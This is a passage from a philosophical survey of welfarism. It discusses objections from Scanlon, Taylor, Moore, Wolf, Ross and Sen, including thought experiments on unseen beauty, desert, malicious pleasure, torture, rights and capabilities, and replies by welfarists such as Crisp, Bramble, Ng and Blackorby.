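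Hurka could avoid this by adding a factual condition, for instance that a good state is good for her only if it is good because it pleases her or fulfils her desires. But this would build a theory of welfare into the meaning of "good for". A list theorist who says that knowledge benefits even people who don't want it would then be contradicting herself, though her claim seems merely controversial. Hurka suspects that philosophers with rival theories of welfare are sometimes talking about different things. Still, with the ordinary notion of "good for", they can disagree about the same thing, and we can say what the self-sacrificing person gave up. These are good reasons to keep the notion, even though nobody has managed to define it.

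### Scanlon's doubts about the usefulness of well-being

Scanlon thinks that no single notion of well-being plays all three roles that philosophers commonly give it: guiding people's choices about their own lives, determining what their friends and parents should promote, and serving as the basis for moral argument. He thinks well-being matters least in people's decisions about their own lives, although one would expect it to matter most there.

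Scanlon calls well-being an "inclusive good", meaning that it consists of things that are good in their own right, such as enjoyment, friendship and success in worthwhile aims. When a person focuses on her own well-being, he says, "it largely disappears, leaving only the values that make it up". For example, someone may say that she listens to music because she enjoys it. It would be true but rather strange for her to add that a life with enjoyment in it is a better life. Similarly, a mathematician works on a problem because it is deep and important. Solving it would make her life go better, but that isn't what makes the problem worth working on.

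In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp answers the version of this argument in Scanlon's later book, *What We Owe to Each Other*. He says the remark about enjoyment sounds strange only because everyone already knows that enjoyment makes a life better, and that it would be natural in an argument with an ascetic. He adds that people do think about their well-being as such. For example, someone who could achieve something significant by enduring several years of discomfort may ask whether it would be worth it in terms of her own well-being.

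Scanlon also denies that well-being is a "sphere of compensation", within which a gain of one kind can fully make up for a loss of another. If it were, a person who gave up comfort now for better health later would lose nothing. But Scanlon finds that this feels like a sacrifice, just as giving up comfort for a friend does. To Crisp, by contrast, giving blood feels like a sacrifice, but going to the dentist feels like weighing present pains against possible future ones. He adds that we can weigh different parts of well-being against each other, as we would have to if offered a highly paid job many miles from our friends and family.

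The dentist example supports Crisp well, because both options involve pain and the patient is trying to have less of it. The example of the distant job supports him less. You do have to choose, but Scanlon can say that you choose by asking what your reasons support on balance, and these might include the interest of the work or a promise to look after your father. You may decide sensibly without working out whether your total well-being would go up or down.

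The lack of a common scale matters more to welfarists than what feels like a sacrifice, because a welfare profile gives each person a single number. Scanlon accepts some rough comparisons. A person is certainly better off if one part of her well-being improves and the rest stays the same. For example, a life that scores 5 for enjoyment and 6 for success in its main aims is better than one that scores 4 and 6. But this principle doesn't rank the first life against one that scores 7 and 4, and Scanlon doubts that any general theory will determine how much each part should count. He thinks that depends on the person's goals and circumstances.

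This is less damaging to welfarism than it may look. If the answer depends on the person, there can still be an answer for each person, and a welfarist could use those answers without a formula that produces them. Where there is no answer, the ranking of outcomes will have gaps. A utilitarian who wants to add up everyone's welfare has a bigger problem, because a sum needs an exact number for each person.

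Scanlon gives well-being a larger role in our thinking about other people, but still a limited one. If you have good reason to become a labour organizer, your friends may have reason to help you, even if the career will leave you worse off overall. He also doubts that we have a general duty to promote strangers' well-being, as opposed to specific duties such as relieving their pain. Crisp replies that when I can't carry out all of these specific duties, I need the notion of well-being to weigh the benefits I could provide against one another. This is a better case for Crisp than the distant job, because I am comparing benefits to people rather than every reason that bears on a choice of career.

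At the end of his lecture Scanlon rejects the idea that well-being is a "master value", from which everything else gets its value. In a footnote, however, he distinguishes this from the moral claim that individual well-being is the only thing of ultimate moral importance, which he says we need to assess on its own merits. That is very close to Moore and Crisp's exclusiveness thesis. They can happily agree that the mathematician's problem is worth solving for its own sake, as long as this gives her no moral reason to solve it. Scanlon's other example is harder for them. He thinks we should treat people fairly because that is a way of treating them that we could justify to them, whether or not it makes anyone's life go better. But someone can hold this and still regard welfare as a perfectly good concept. (His objections to adding up different people's gains and losses are a separate matter.)

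### Taylor's irreducibly social goods

In *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990), Taylor argues against the view that "all goods are in the last analysis the goods of individuals". On the paper's last page, he writes, "This is what's wrong with welfarism" (quoted in Rothfork, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*).

Taylor does not think every public benefit is a counterexample. A dam protects everyone who lives along the stream, but it is good only because it benefits individuals, even though we may not be able to say exactly who they are. Vuille (2013), in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, illustrates the point with four friends who rent a car for a holiday. The car is good for the group, but this seems to mean only that it is good for the friends. A good is irreducibly social if its value to the group can't be broken down into its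 value to the members.

Taylor's main examples are cultures and languages. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, explains the argument by comparing a language with the things people say in it. Each remark needs the language in order to mean anything, so a language is more than the sum of what its speakers have said. Taylor thinks culture relates to action in the same way. Neolithic farmers in Upper Syria, for instance, could not have described a woman as sophisticated, because their language had no place for the idea. If culture makes our actions and characters possible, anyone who values human agency must value culture too. Culture is also more than a useful tool, because we can't describe the goods it makes possible and then look for another way to get them. Taylor concludes that we should foster cultures "not as contingent instruments, but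 for themselves".

This could mean only that people have to create and enjoy such goods together. Vuille's examples are friendship, love, parties and sporting contests, which are good for one participant only if they are also good for others. Welfarists can accept this. Suppose that four people speak a language, and that each gains one unit of welfare for every other person who speaks it. Each gains 3, for a total of 12. If one of them gives it up, she loses 3 and the other three lose 1 each, so the total falls to 6. Counting only her loss would miss half of the total loss, but all of it is still a loss to one or another of the four.

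Taylor's conclusion threatens welfarism only if it means that some of a culture's value is not value for any individual. Outcome welfarism is false if it would be bad for a small language to die out even when its speakers are equally fluent in a larger one and everyone, now and in the future, would be exactly as well off without it.

The argument from agency doesn't show that culture has value beyond its value for individuals. Even if culture matters because agency does, agents are individual people, and the value of agency may be its value for them. Taylor also can't rely on the point that culture is more than a tool, because an objective list theorist can say that taking part in a culture is itself one of the things that make a life good. Culture would then be intrinsically good for the people who take part in it, and a welfarist could agree that it is worth fostering for itself in that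 sense.

Keba contrasts Taylor with liberals such as Raz and Kwame Anthony Appiah, who also think that people can't become autonomous without a suitable society, but who trace that society's value to the individuals who live in it. Taylor wants to say that it has some further value. But Keba also points out that Taylor is not a collectivist who thinks that communities are moral persons. So he can't easily say that the further value is welfare that belongs to the community. It would have to be good simpliciter, like the value that Nagel finds in a new theorem.

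Vuille asks whether irreducibly social goods exist, but finds that Taylor defines his key terms poorly. Vuille pieces together a definition from two of Taylor's essays and concludes that none of Taylor's own examples fits it. To show that a culture has value beyond its value for individuals, Taylor would need a case in which its survival benefits nobody and still seems worth something. People live by the languages and practices he discusses, so we would expect their loss to be bad even if cultures had value only for individuals.

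## Beauty, desert and malicious pleasure as counterexamples

### Two worlds that nobody sees

G. E. Moore had already described a case of the kind Taylor needs in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore replied that he did think it rational. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth". No human being could ever live in either world, so nobody would enjoy the first or hate the second. Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if we could produce one of the two, we ought to produce that one.

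G. E. Moore excludes only human beings from his two worlds. For the case to count against welfarism, we must suppose that neither world contains animals either, since a dolphin, for example, would be better off in the beautiful world's sea than in the ugly world's filth. Then neither world contains any welfare. Pure welfarists, who count only levels of welfare, can't rank the beautiful world higher. Impure welfarists also count facts such as who deserves their welfare, but an empty world has no facts of that kind, so they can't rank it higher either. If Moore is right that the beautiful world is better, every version of outcome welfarism is false.

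In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), Crisp sees no reason to bring about the beautiful world unless some sentient being would benefit from making or contemplating it. He adds that if making it reduced well-being, there would be a reason against doing so. Fletcher, in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007), points out that this addition does not rule out reasons unrelated to welfare, since someone can accept such reasons and still think that reasons of welfare always override them. G. E. Moore comes close to saying this himself. He allows that in any actual choice, some effects on conscious beings ought to come before mere beauty. He needs to claim only that beauty would count if nothing better were at stake.

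The rest of Crisp's reply does answer the case, but only by rejecting the intuition. A welfarist would do better to explain why other people have it. Perhaps we picture the two worlds as if we were looking at them, and so bring back the spectator whom the case excludes. A welfarist who accepts this explanation can still prefer beautiful surroundings wherever someone might see them, and need only concede that a heap of filth is no worse than a mountain range if neither ever affects anyone.

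According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), G. E. Moore wrote later in *Principia Ethica* that beauty on its own has little value at most and may have none, and in *Ethics* (1912) he implicitly denied that it has any. The beauty case is much weaker evidence against welfarism if even Moore, who devised it, stopped relying on it.

He did think that real beauty makes a difference when somebody is admiring it. His principle of organic unities holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that admiring an imaginary mountain is worth 3, and that a real mountain nobody sees is worth 0. Admiring the real mountain might be worth 8, because the combination adds 5. A hedonist can't explain the extra 5 if the two experiences feel the same. But a list theorist can say that admiring real beauty benefits a person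 more than admiring imaginary beauty, so this is an objection to hedonism and not to welfarism.

### Great art

Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-nothings*, rejects welfarism but finds G. E. Moore's view obscure and implausible. She thinks a great painting in a vault would not be worth saving if it would self-destruct as soon as anyone tampered with it. Her counterexamples to welfarism are works that people do see. There is more great art than anyone has time for, so if one painting had been missing from a museum, visitors would have found another just as good. Her example is the seventeenth-century Dutch painter Gerrit Dou. If he had become a chemist, he might have flourished just as well, and the people who bought and studied his work would have learned as much from other painters' work and enjoyed it as much. Arguably nobody would have been worse off, yet Wolf thinks it would have been a great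 shame if Dou had not painted.

Wolf grants that Dou's paintings benefit people in what she calls the ordinary sense. In this sense, a man who saves a drowning child benefits the child even if someone else would otherwise have done it. A benefit in her "robust" sense requires that somebody would have been worse off without it. Wolf thinks that we should value Dou's paintings for their quality, and that neither kind of benefit explains why we should value them.

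Bramble gives two replies in *On Susan Wolf's “Good-For-Nothings”*. The first is that almost every great work means more to some people than anything they would have found in its place. He especially loves the songs of the harpist Joanna Newsom, for example, and doubts that whatever the radio might have played instead would have appealed to him nearly as much. The second is that a welfarist only has to show that a good thing makes someone better off in one respect, not that it leaves anyone better off overall. Suppose a museum visitor gets 10 units of welfare from a painting by Dou and would have got 10 from the picture that would have hung there instead. Her total is the same either way, but without the Dou she would have missed a pleasure that no other painting can give.

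Bramble's first reply is plausible for most great works, but Wolf needs only one exception. His second reply covers the exceptions too, though it explains less than it seems to. Without the Dou, the visitor would have had a pleasure that only the other picture can give, so each outcome is better than the other in one respect and neither is better overall. This comparison may explain why losing Dou would be a shame, just as we may regret the pleasure Ann misses when we give a larger one to Bob. But it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the world would have been worse overall without his paintings.

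Wolf also argues that welfarists get the order of explanation wrong. People seem to enjoy Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* more than George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, but we think *Middlemarch* is more valuable. A welfarist may reply that *Middlemarch* offers readers some further benefit. Wolf suspects that any plausible account of that benefit will assume that the novel, or what it develops in us, is already good. If she is right, *Middlemarch* has value that no fact about welfare explains, and both pure and impure welfarism are false.

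Bramble answers that people who understand *Middlemarch* get more pleasure from it than they could from a thriller, though the pleasure of absorption is harder to notice than excitement. He adds that great works give pleasures unlike any others, and that a new kind of pleasure adds much more to a life than a repeated one. But this implies, implausibly, that someone who loves the same oatmeal every morning gains little or nothing from the pleasure itself, although it may help her get through the day.

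Wolf explains why *Middlemarch* is the better novel by pointing to its structure, its prose and its insight into character and society. A list theorist can reply more simply that reading a book with these features is good for people, without claiming that the book has value apart from its readers. Wolf could ask why these features benefit us and a thriller's plot twists don't. The list theorist may have no further answer, but Wolf admits that she can't yet say what is so good about beauty or knowledge either.

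### The virtuous and the vicious

W. D. Ross described a case in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that many people find more convincing than the case of unseen beauty. Bramble quotes it in his encyclopedia entry on welfarism. Ross imagined two universes with the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are all happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first much better.

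Fletcher gives a milder version in which nobody need be miserable. Two worlds contain equal numbers of virtuous and vicious people, and differ only in which group is better off. With one person in each group, the welfare levels are as follows:

| | Virtuous | Vicious | Total | Total if the virtuous count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 110 | 100 | 210 | 320 |
| World 2 | 100 | 110 | 210 | 310 |

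Fletcher thinks that we have more reason to bring about World 1, and that Crisp should have tested his welfarism against a case like this. It is a harder test than unseen beauty. Keller's complaint about making people worse off for no one's benefit does not apply to choosing World 1, because the virtuous person gains 10. But both worlds contain the same two levels of welfare, so a pure welfarist has no reason to prefer either.

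An impure welfarist can let a person's character affect how much their welfare counts. The last column of the table does this with the formula

*W* = 2*v* + *w*,

where *v* is the virtuous person's welfare and *w* is the vicious person's. *W* still rises whenever either of them gains. But it depends on more than their welfare levels, since if they exchanged characters and kept the same welfare, the weights would change places and *W* would change too. So the case may refute pure welfarism, but impure welfarism can accommodate it.

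Bramble mentions that a pure welfarist could resist by saying that wicked people cannot flourish. A rich and cheerful tyrant would then not really be doing well, so his welfare would not be what bothers us. A hedonist can't say this if the tyrant is enjoying himself. The reply also doesn't deal with Fletcher's worlds, whose numbers already stand for welfare. If a vicious person can't reach 110, we can lower all the figures until they are possible and ask the same question. To rule out every such comparison, the welfarist would have to say that nothing makes a vicious person better or worse off, but a toothache makes even a tyrant worse off.

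The pure welfarist does better to explain the intuition away. We usually want good people to prosper for reasons of welfare. Rewarding them encourages others to behave well, and vicious people with more money and power can do more harm. These reasons may still influence us when we consider a case that rules them out. This explanation is fairly convincing for Fletcher's worlds, where everyone is doing well and the difference is small. It is much harder to accept for Ross's, because a pure welfarist has to say that a universe where the cruel thrive and the kind suffer is no worse than one where the kind thrive and the cruel suffer.

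Kant went further than preferring that good people do well. Fletcher cites Kant as saying that an island community about to disperse should still execute its last murderer. If the execution would deter nobody, comfort nobody and prevent no further crime, it would make one man worse off and benefit no one.

G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities shows how punishment could still make an outcome better. Suppose a man's vice has a value of −10 and his suffering a value of −5, but the combination of the two adds 8 because he deserves to suffer. The outcome is worth −10 if he goes unpunished and −7 if he is punished. The suffering remains bad in itself, so people can be sorry to inflict it and still think justice requires it. An impure welfarist can accept most of this. She can't count the badness of the vice, which isn't a fact about welfare, but she can count his suffering and the fact that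 he deserves it, which have a combined value of 3.

Kant's case therefore threatens only pure welfarism about outcomes, and only if executing the murderer makes the outcome better. Someone could think that the islanders have a duty to execute him even if that wouldn't improve the outcome. That would be an objection to Moore and Crisp's exclusiveness thesis, because the duty wouldn't rest on anybody's well-being. But welfarists of either kind can reject Kant's verdict without losing much plausibility. Many people who agree with Ross see no point in a killing that helps nobody, and Fletcher doesn't think Kant is among the most plausible opponents Crisp could have chosen.

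### Enjoying someone else's misfortune

Suppose a man hears that a rival is ill and spends a happy evening thinking about it. The rival never finds out and would have been just as ill anyway. The man gains welfare and nobody loses any, so a pure welfarist must say that his enjoyment makes the outcome better. Many people think it adds no value, and some, including G. E. Moore, think that enjoying another person's pain for its own sake is an evil.

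Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, accepts that malicious pleasure is good. He calls it "wretched", but says that until it has bad consequences it is as good as any other pleasure that is no more intense. Irwin Goldstein tries to make this easier to believe. In *Pleasure and pain* (1989), he argues that all pleasure is good in itself, and in a later paper, which Bramble quotes, he says that malicious pleasure involves two values. It is bad because it is morally offensive, and good because it benefits the person who feels it. We may think the pleasure is worthless because we confuse its value with that person's character.

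This helps a pure welfarist only if the offensiveness makes the man bad without making the outcome worse. If it also makes the outcome worse, something besides welfare affects the value of outcomes. So the welfarist has to judge the man and the outcome separately, as Ng does with motives and consequences.

We can test Goldstein's explanation by keeping the man's character the same. Suppose he is equally spiteful in two outcomes, but in one the news never reaches him and he has a dull evening. If we objected only to his character, we should think the outcome in which he enjoys the news is better. Bentham would think so, but many people will still hesitate. Goldstein could reply that actually feeling the malice makes the man worse than just being disposed to feel it. That is a fair reply, but it makes it harder to show that we are confusing the pleasure with the man's character when we object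 to the pleasure itself.

Fred Feldman, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), suggests that pleasure in something ugly, false or bestial might be worth less to the person who feels it. Crisp has also argued, according to PhilPapers' *The Value of Pleasure*, that the value of a pleasure for a person may depend on what the pleasure is in. On a view like this, the man's evening was worth less than 10 units to him, but a discount of half would still leave it worth 5, and so would still make the outcome better. A pure welfarist can conclude that his pleasure adds nothing only if she discounts it completely, and that it makes the outcome worse only if she says it is bad for him, however much he enjoys it.

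Some people will accept even that evil pleasures do no good to the person who feels them. For a child's own sake, parents might want the child not to enjoy cruelty, and *No, It Isn't* (Playford, 2018) argues that we need not count evil pleasures as good for us. This is harder for a hedonist, who has to explain why one of two equally enjoyable evenings does a person no good. Feldman apparently doesn't rely on the adjustment. A review of his book *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as something he offers to objectors. He himself goes further and gives up basing the value of a world on the value of the lives in it.

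An impure welfarist can say that the evening is worth 10 to the man but makes the outcome no better, because malicious pleasure is the wrong kind of welfare. So this case, like Ross's, is a problem only for pure welfarism.

Fletcher has another example involving malice that impure welfarists can't answer so easily. You can stop only one of two drivers, each about to run over an unconscious person with a digger, one by accident and the other on purpose. Fletcher sees some merit in the view that you have more reason to stop the malicious driver, because that driver would be acting wrongly. We can suppose that the two victims would lose the same amount of welfare and are equally deserving. An impure welfarist then finds no difference between their losses, so if wrongness itself gives you a reason, the exclusiveness thesis is false. Both pure and impure welfarists can reply that a malicious driver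 is more likely to try again, which explains much of the intuition, though perhaps not all of it.

### What impure welfarists give up

A pure welfarist who explains these intuitions away must accept some unattractive conclusions, especially about Ross's universes. An impure welfarist avoids several of them by counting more facts about welfare, but then has trouble using Keller's argument against other views.

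The formula that counts a virtuous person's welfare double can favour a change that makes one person worse off and nobody better off, even though *W* rises whenever anyone gains. If a vicious person with a welfare of 100 became virtuous, and this lowered her welfare to 99 without affecting anyone else, the value of the outcome would rise from 100 to 198.

Discounting malicious pleasure has a similar result. If such pleasure counts for nothing, an outcome in which the man gets 1 unit of innocent pleasure is better than one in which he gets 10 units from gloating, even though he would have 9 fewer units of pleasure and no one else would gain.

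Many people will accept both verdicts. But an impure welfarist who accepts them can't object to sacrificing a little welfare for G. E. Moore's beautiful world merely because doing so benefits nobody.

She can still say that desert and malice concern somebody's welfare, while an unseen mountain doesn't. This is a real difference, but she needs a reason to think it matters. She might appeal to the idea that nothing would be good or bad in a world without sentient beings, which is consistent with her view but not with G. E. Moore's original view. However, Wolf's view is also consistent with this idea, because Wolf thinks paintings and novels would be worthless if nobody could appreciate them.

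## Sen's objection that facts about welfare are not enough

Ross's two universes contain equal amounts of happiness and misery, but most people think one of them is better. Sen makes a similar objection to welfarism, using more familiar cases of hunger, torture, censorship and unequal pay. He argues that knowing how well off everyone is in two outcomes may not be enough to judge which is better.

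### What a welfarist may not take into account

Sen and Williams's claim that utilitarianism excludes certain kinds of information applies an idea from Sen's earlier work. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen 1977) explains that if a moral principle excludes some kind of information, changing only that information can't change the judgement. For example, if a judge must ignore people's names, swapping two names makes no difference to her verdict. Similarly, a welfarist must call two countries equally good if both have the welfare profile (9, 9, 9), even if one holds elections and a hereditary ruler governs the other.

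Many economists have accepted this limit. In *Pigou's “Old” Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen's Non-Consequentialist Economics*, Suzumura (2016) describes how Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson replaced the utilitarian sum with a more general function of people's utilities. This allowed many more ways to rank outcomes but added no new information for ranking them. John Hicks, another founder of this "new" welfare economics, gave up the restriction to welfare in the late 1950s, about twenty years before Sen's best-known papers against it.

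The restriction follows from conditions that look fairly modest. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, prove that a ranking of outcomes must ignore everything but utilities if it meets these three:

1. Unlimited domain: it can rank outcomes whatever people's utilities are and whatever else is true.
2. Pareto indifference: if everyone is equally well off in two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good.
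3. Independence: the ranking of two outcomes depends only on facts about those two, which may include facts unrelated to welfare.

The proof works roughly as follows. Suppose that outcomes A and B both include a free press and that A is better. Suppose also that outcomes A\* and B\* have the same utilities as A and B, respectively, but no free press. By Pareto indifference, A\* is exactly as good as A and B\* is exactly as good as B, so A\* is better than B\*. Independence ensures that A\* stays better than B\* whatever other outcomes we compare them with. Taking away the free press therefore can't reverse the ranking unless it changes somebody's utility.

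Sen rejects Pareto indifference. Blackorby and colleagues defend it by appealing to Robert Goodin's principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. This principle is close to Keller's complaint about values that are of no good to anyone. The proof usefully shows how much follows from Pareto indifference, but someone who thinks a free press would matter even if it left everyone's welfare unchanged will find no reason in it to accept that condition.

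A welfarist can still use other facts as evidence about welfare. Ng (1981), in *Welfarism: A Defence against Sen's Attack*, treats income equality as such evidence. He thinks governments pay attention to it mainly because they know too little about people's welfare to judge it directly. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, point out that a welfarist can have many objections to a market in kidneys. Sellers may be badly informed or sacrifice their long-term health for quick money, a few powerful buyers may exploit sellers' desperation, and criminals may start stealing organs.

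### Hunger and torture

Sen's most famous case against Pareto indifference dates from 1979. Blackorby and colleagues give it with the following utilities:

| | No change | Transfer of food | Torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Person 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 150 | 150 |

At the start, person 1 is poor and hungry, and person 2 is rich and well fed. The government could tax person 2 to feed person 1. Or it could leave person 1 hungry but let him torture person 2, which person 1, a sadist, would greatly enjoy. We assume that the numbers measure each person's welfare correctly and that nobody else is affected.

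The transfer raises both total welfare and the welfare of the worse-off person, so a utilitarian will call it an improvement, and so will a welfarist who favours the worse off. But the torture produces the same welfare levels, so they must call it an improvement too. Sen concludes that we should give up Pareto indifference, and therefore welfarism.

Sen wants to claim that the torture makes the outcome worse than the transfer does, not only that the torture is wrong. Someone could accept that it is wrong but deny that it makes the outcome worse, much as the surgeon who refuses to kill one patient can admit that five survivors would be a better outcome. The abstract of *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (Sen 1979) presents the paper as a critique of utilitarianism that doesn't dispute consequentialism. A consequentialist can condemn the torture only if it makes the outcome worse. Since an outcome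 includes the acts that lead to it, Sen can count the torture itself as one of its bad features.

Blackorby and colleagues reply that we think torture is bad because of what it does to people. Victims suffer terribly at the time and, if they survive, for many years afterwards. To accept the example, we would have to believe that torturing someone could do a hungry man as much good as decent meals, and that losing some food could be as bad for a rich man as being tortured. The example also leaves out indirect effects. No reasonable government would pass a law allowing one named person to torture another, and a more general law would lead to much more cruelty. Ng similarly regards the ban on torture as a derived principle that protects welfare in the long run, because breaking it even once would affect people's attitudes and how they live together.

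These replies explain why a welfarist should support a ban on torture in any actual country. They don't show that the torture in the example is worse than the transfer, because Sen has already included the pain, the trauma and any later effects in the numbers. Ng and Blackorby and colleagues therefore have to accept that the two outcomes would be equally good if the numbers were right, and say that our intuitions about such a strange case are unreliable. This is a reasonable reply about torture. To have a welfare of 80, person 2 would need very large benefits to make up for his suffering, and it is hard to keep them in mind while imagining the torture, so we probably go on thinking of him as much worse off than a man who has paid a tax.

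An impure welfarist, in Bramble's sense, can answer more simply by giving less weight to cruel pleasures. Person 1 gains 30 units of welfare from the torture, all from cruelty. If cruel pleasures count for half, his gain is worth 15, and the value of the outcome is 55 + 80 = 135. This is less than the 140 at the start, so the torture makes things worse. In *Equality of What?*, Sen argues that anyone who discounts some pleasures because of their source has rejected welfarism. That is true of welfarism as he defines it, which allows only the amounts of utility to count. The torture case is therefore an objection to pure welfarism, but an impure welfarist can agree with Sen about the case.

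### Prude, Lewd and the right to read

In 1970 Sen had already argued that rights can conflict with a much weaker condition than welfarism, the weak Pareto principle. According to this principle, one outcome is better than another if it is better for everybody. His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd be corrupted by it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, because she thinks it would do him good, but would rather read it herself than have nobody read it.

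Suppose each person has a right to decide whether to read the book, and we express these rights in the ranking of outcomes:

1. Nobody reading is better than Prude reading, because Prude would rather not read it.
2. Lewd reading is better than nobody reading, because Lewd would rather read it.
3. Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, because both of them prefer it.

The three judgements form a cycle. Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so there is no best outcome and no consistent ranking. We have to give up the Pareto principle or one of the rights. All the usual welfarist rules satisfy the Pareto principle, so they are incompatible with unconditional rights of this kind.

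Blackorby and colleagues use a similar case about a violent film to argue that rights should depend on circumstances. Each pair of numbers gives the utility of person 1, then of person 2:

| | Person 1 sees it | Person 2 sees it | Nobody sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is affected only by their own choice | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Each also cares about the other's choice | (2, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |

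Rights cause no trouble with the numbers in the upper row. Person 2 decides to see the film, person 1 decides not to, and both are better off than if only person 1 saw it. The lower row has the same structure as Sen's case. Blackorby and colleagues argue that such rights make sense partly because a choice usually affects the person who makes it far more than anyone else. When it doesn't, they think we can reasonably withdraw the right, which removes the cycle.

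This makes rights very weak. In the lower row, seeing the film rather than staying at home raises person 2 from 1 to 2 but lowers person 1 from 3 to 1. Person 2 would lose the right to see it just because person 1 minds so much. On this proposal, we could lose the right to read or watch what we like when other people strongly disapprove, which is when that right is most valuable.

A welfarist does better to question whether the numbers measure welfare. Ng distinguishes people's preferences from their welfare, which he takes to be happiness. He writes his own preferences as

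*u*ₖ = *w*ₖ + *a* × (the welfare of everyone else),

where *w*ₖ is his own welfare and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much he cares about other people. For instance, someone might volunteer for a fatal mission to save his country although he would have been happier staying at home. A social welfare function that already includes everybody's welfare shouldn't also include Ng's concern for them, since that would count the same welfare twice.

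Prude's objection to Lewd's reading is similar in that it concerns her character and not his own life. If it doesn't affect his welfare, we can ignore it when we compare how well off people are. If we ignore Lewd's wish to improve Prude for the same reason, the cycle disappears, because each person is then affected only by their own reading.

This works less well if Prude is really miserable at the thought of Lewd with the book, because a hedonist has to count that misery. Sen and Williams report the economist James Mirrlees's suggestion that we might ignore such effects when a person could simply decide not to be unhappy. Another economist, Peter Hammond, revises people's utilities to take account of rights and still calls the result "utility". Sen and Williams question how far anyone can redefine the word and still hold the same theory. If we leave out Prude's misery only because Lewd has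 a right to read, we are no longer judging the outcome by welfare alone.

Rights can also limit what people may do without affecting the ranking of outcomes, just as a constraint in a computer program can rule out an action however good its results. An outcome welfarist could then say that it would be better if Prude read the book, but that Lewd is entitled to read it and nobody may stop her. Prude and Lewd could still agree that only Prude will read it, and both would be happier. Sen's argument is therefore most damaging to a consequentialist who also wants rights to be unconditional.

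### Contentment and capabilities

Wayne Sumner separates two complaints in Sen's attack on welfarism. The first is that some things matter apart from anyone's welfare. The second is that utility, understood as pleasure or fulfilled desire, is a poor measure of how well a person's life is going. The second complaint applies only to subjective theories of welfare, which make a person's welfare depend on her own feelings or attitudes, so a welfarist could agree with it.

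Sen defines welfarism in terms of utility, which makes this distinction harder to see. In *Equality of What?*, he calls a view non-welfarist if it judges people's well-being partly by objective facts, such as whether they are hungry, cold or oppressed. On this definition, an objective list theorist can't be a welfarist even if she thinks nothing matters except how well people's lives go.

Sen's example is a disabled man who is as happy as anyone else. Perhaps he has a cheerful temperament, or his heart leaps up whenever he sees a rainbow, or he expects a reward in the afterlife. Suppose that he and his neighbour both have a utility of 70. A sum of money could buy him a wheelchair, which would raise his utility by 1, or buy her a holiday, which would raise hers by 3. A utilitarian would pay for the holiday. A welfarist who favours the worse off has no reason to help him instead, because he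 isn't worse off. (Sen's better-known "pleasure-wizard", who gets unusually large amounts of utility from income, is a problem only for adding up utilities.)

Sen thinks the man still has a claim to help, because he can't move about. Sen calls the ability to move about a basic capability, along with the ability to get enough food, have clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. Rawls's social primary goods, which include income and basic liberties, don't explain the claim either, because the man may have as many of these goods as his neighbour but be able to do less with them.

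In other cases people are content because they have adapted to deprivation. Blackorby and colleagues quote Sen's later remark that people such as slaves and the destitute may "have the courage to desire little". Suppose a husband forbids his wife to take a job, and after some years she stops wanting one. Her satisfaction with her life might rise from 4 to 7 although she is no freer. If we measure her welfare by her satisfaction, we will underestimate what she has lost and may even conclude that her situation has improved.

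Blackorby and colleagues accept that what people actually want may not be good for them. They favour theories that identify welfare with what a person would want if she were fully informed and perhaps also autonomous. This is a good reply in the wife's case, since she might want a job again if she had more experience of working and less reason to fear her husband. It is less convincing for the cheerful disabled man, who may already be fully informed and autonomous.

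Some people will conclude that his life is going as well as his neighbour's. Those who agree with Sen need a theory on which mobility benefits him even if it hardly makes him happier, and a welfarist can hold such a theory. Blackorby and colleagues point out that we can include capabilities in an account of welfare if we can rank combinations of what a person achieves and what he is able to do. On such an account, being mobile and content could be much better for him than being immobile and equally content. The wheelchair might then raise his welfare by 10, and a welfarist would buy it.

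The ranking would be hard to construct because we would have to decide how much mobility is worth compared with, say, taking part in social life. Sen admits that capabilities raise this problem too, and thinks the answer will depend partly on a society's conventions. He also says that equality of basic capabilities is only a partial guide to what equality requires, and that morality isn't only about equality. So even if he is right about the disabled man, he hasn't described a complete alternative to judging outcomes by welfare.

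Moore and Crisp, who reject Sen's criticism, can accept everything he says about adaptation, because their exclusiveness thesis is about well-being, not satisfaction. But this doesn't answer the torture case, where we assume that the numbers measure well-being correctly.

### Equal welfare and unfair treatment

Sen can reject welfarism without denying that welfare is important. Sen and Williams describe a position on which nothing matters unless it gives somebody some utility, but the amount of utility doesn't determine how much it matters. They acknowledge the awkward result that freedom of speech might be extremely valuable as long as one person gets the slightest pleasure from it, and then become worthless if that person loses interest. Someone who thinks freedom of speech is important for its own sake would do better to say that it has some value even when nobody benefits.

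Unfair pay is a better test of this than torture, because it is easier to imagine someone who has been paid unfairly but is no worse off. In *Equality of What?*, Sen argues that a woman should get the same wage as the men she works with because she does the same work, whether or not her well-being is lower than theirs. He also thinks that the claim not to be exploited may rest on the view that people deserve what they have produced. He finds it hard to believe that the social movements that made such demands were asking only for more welfare.

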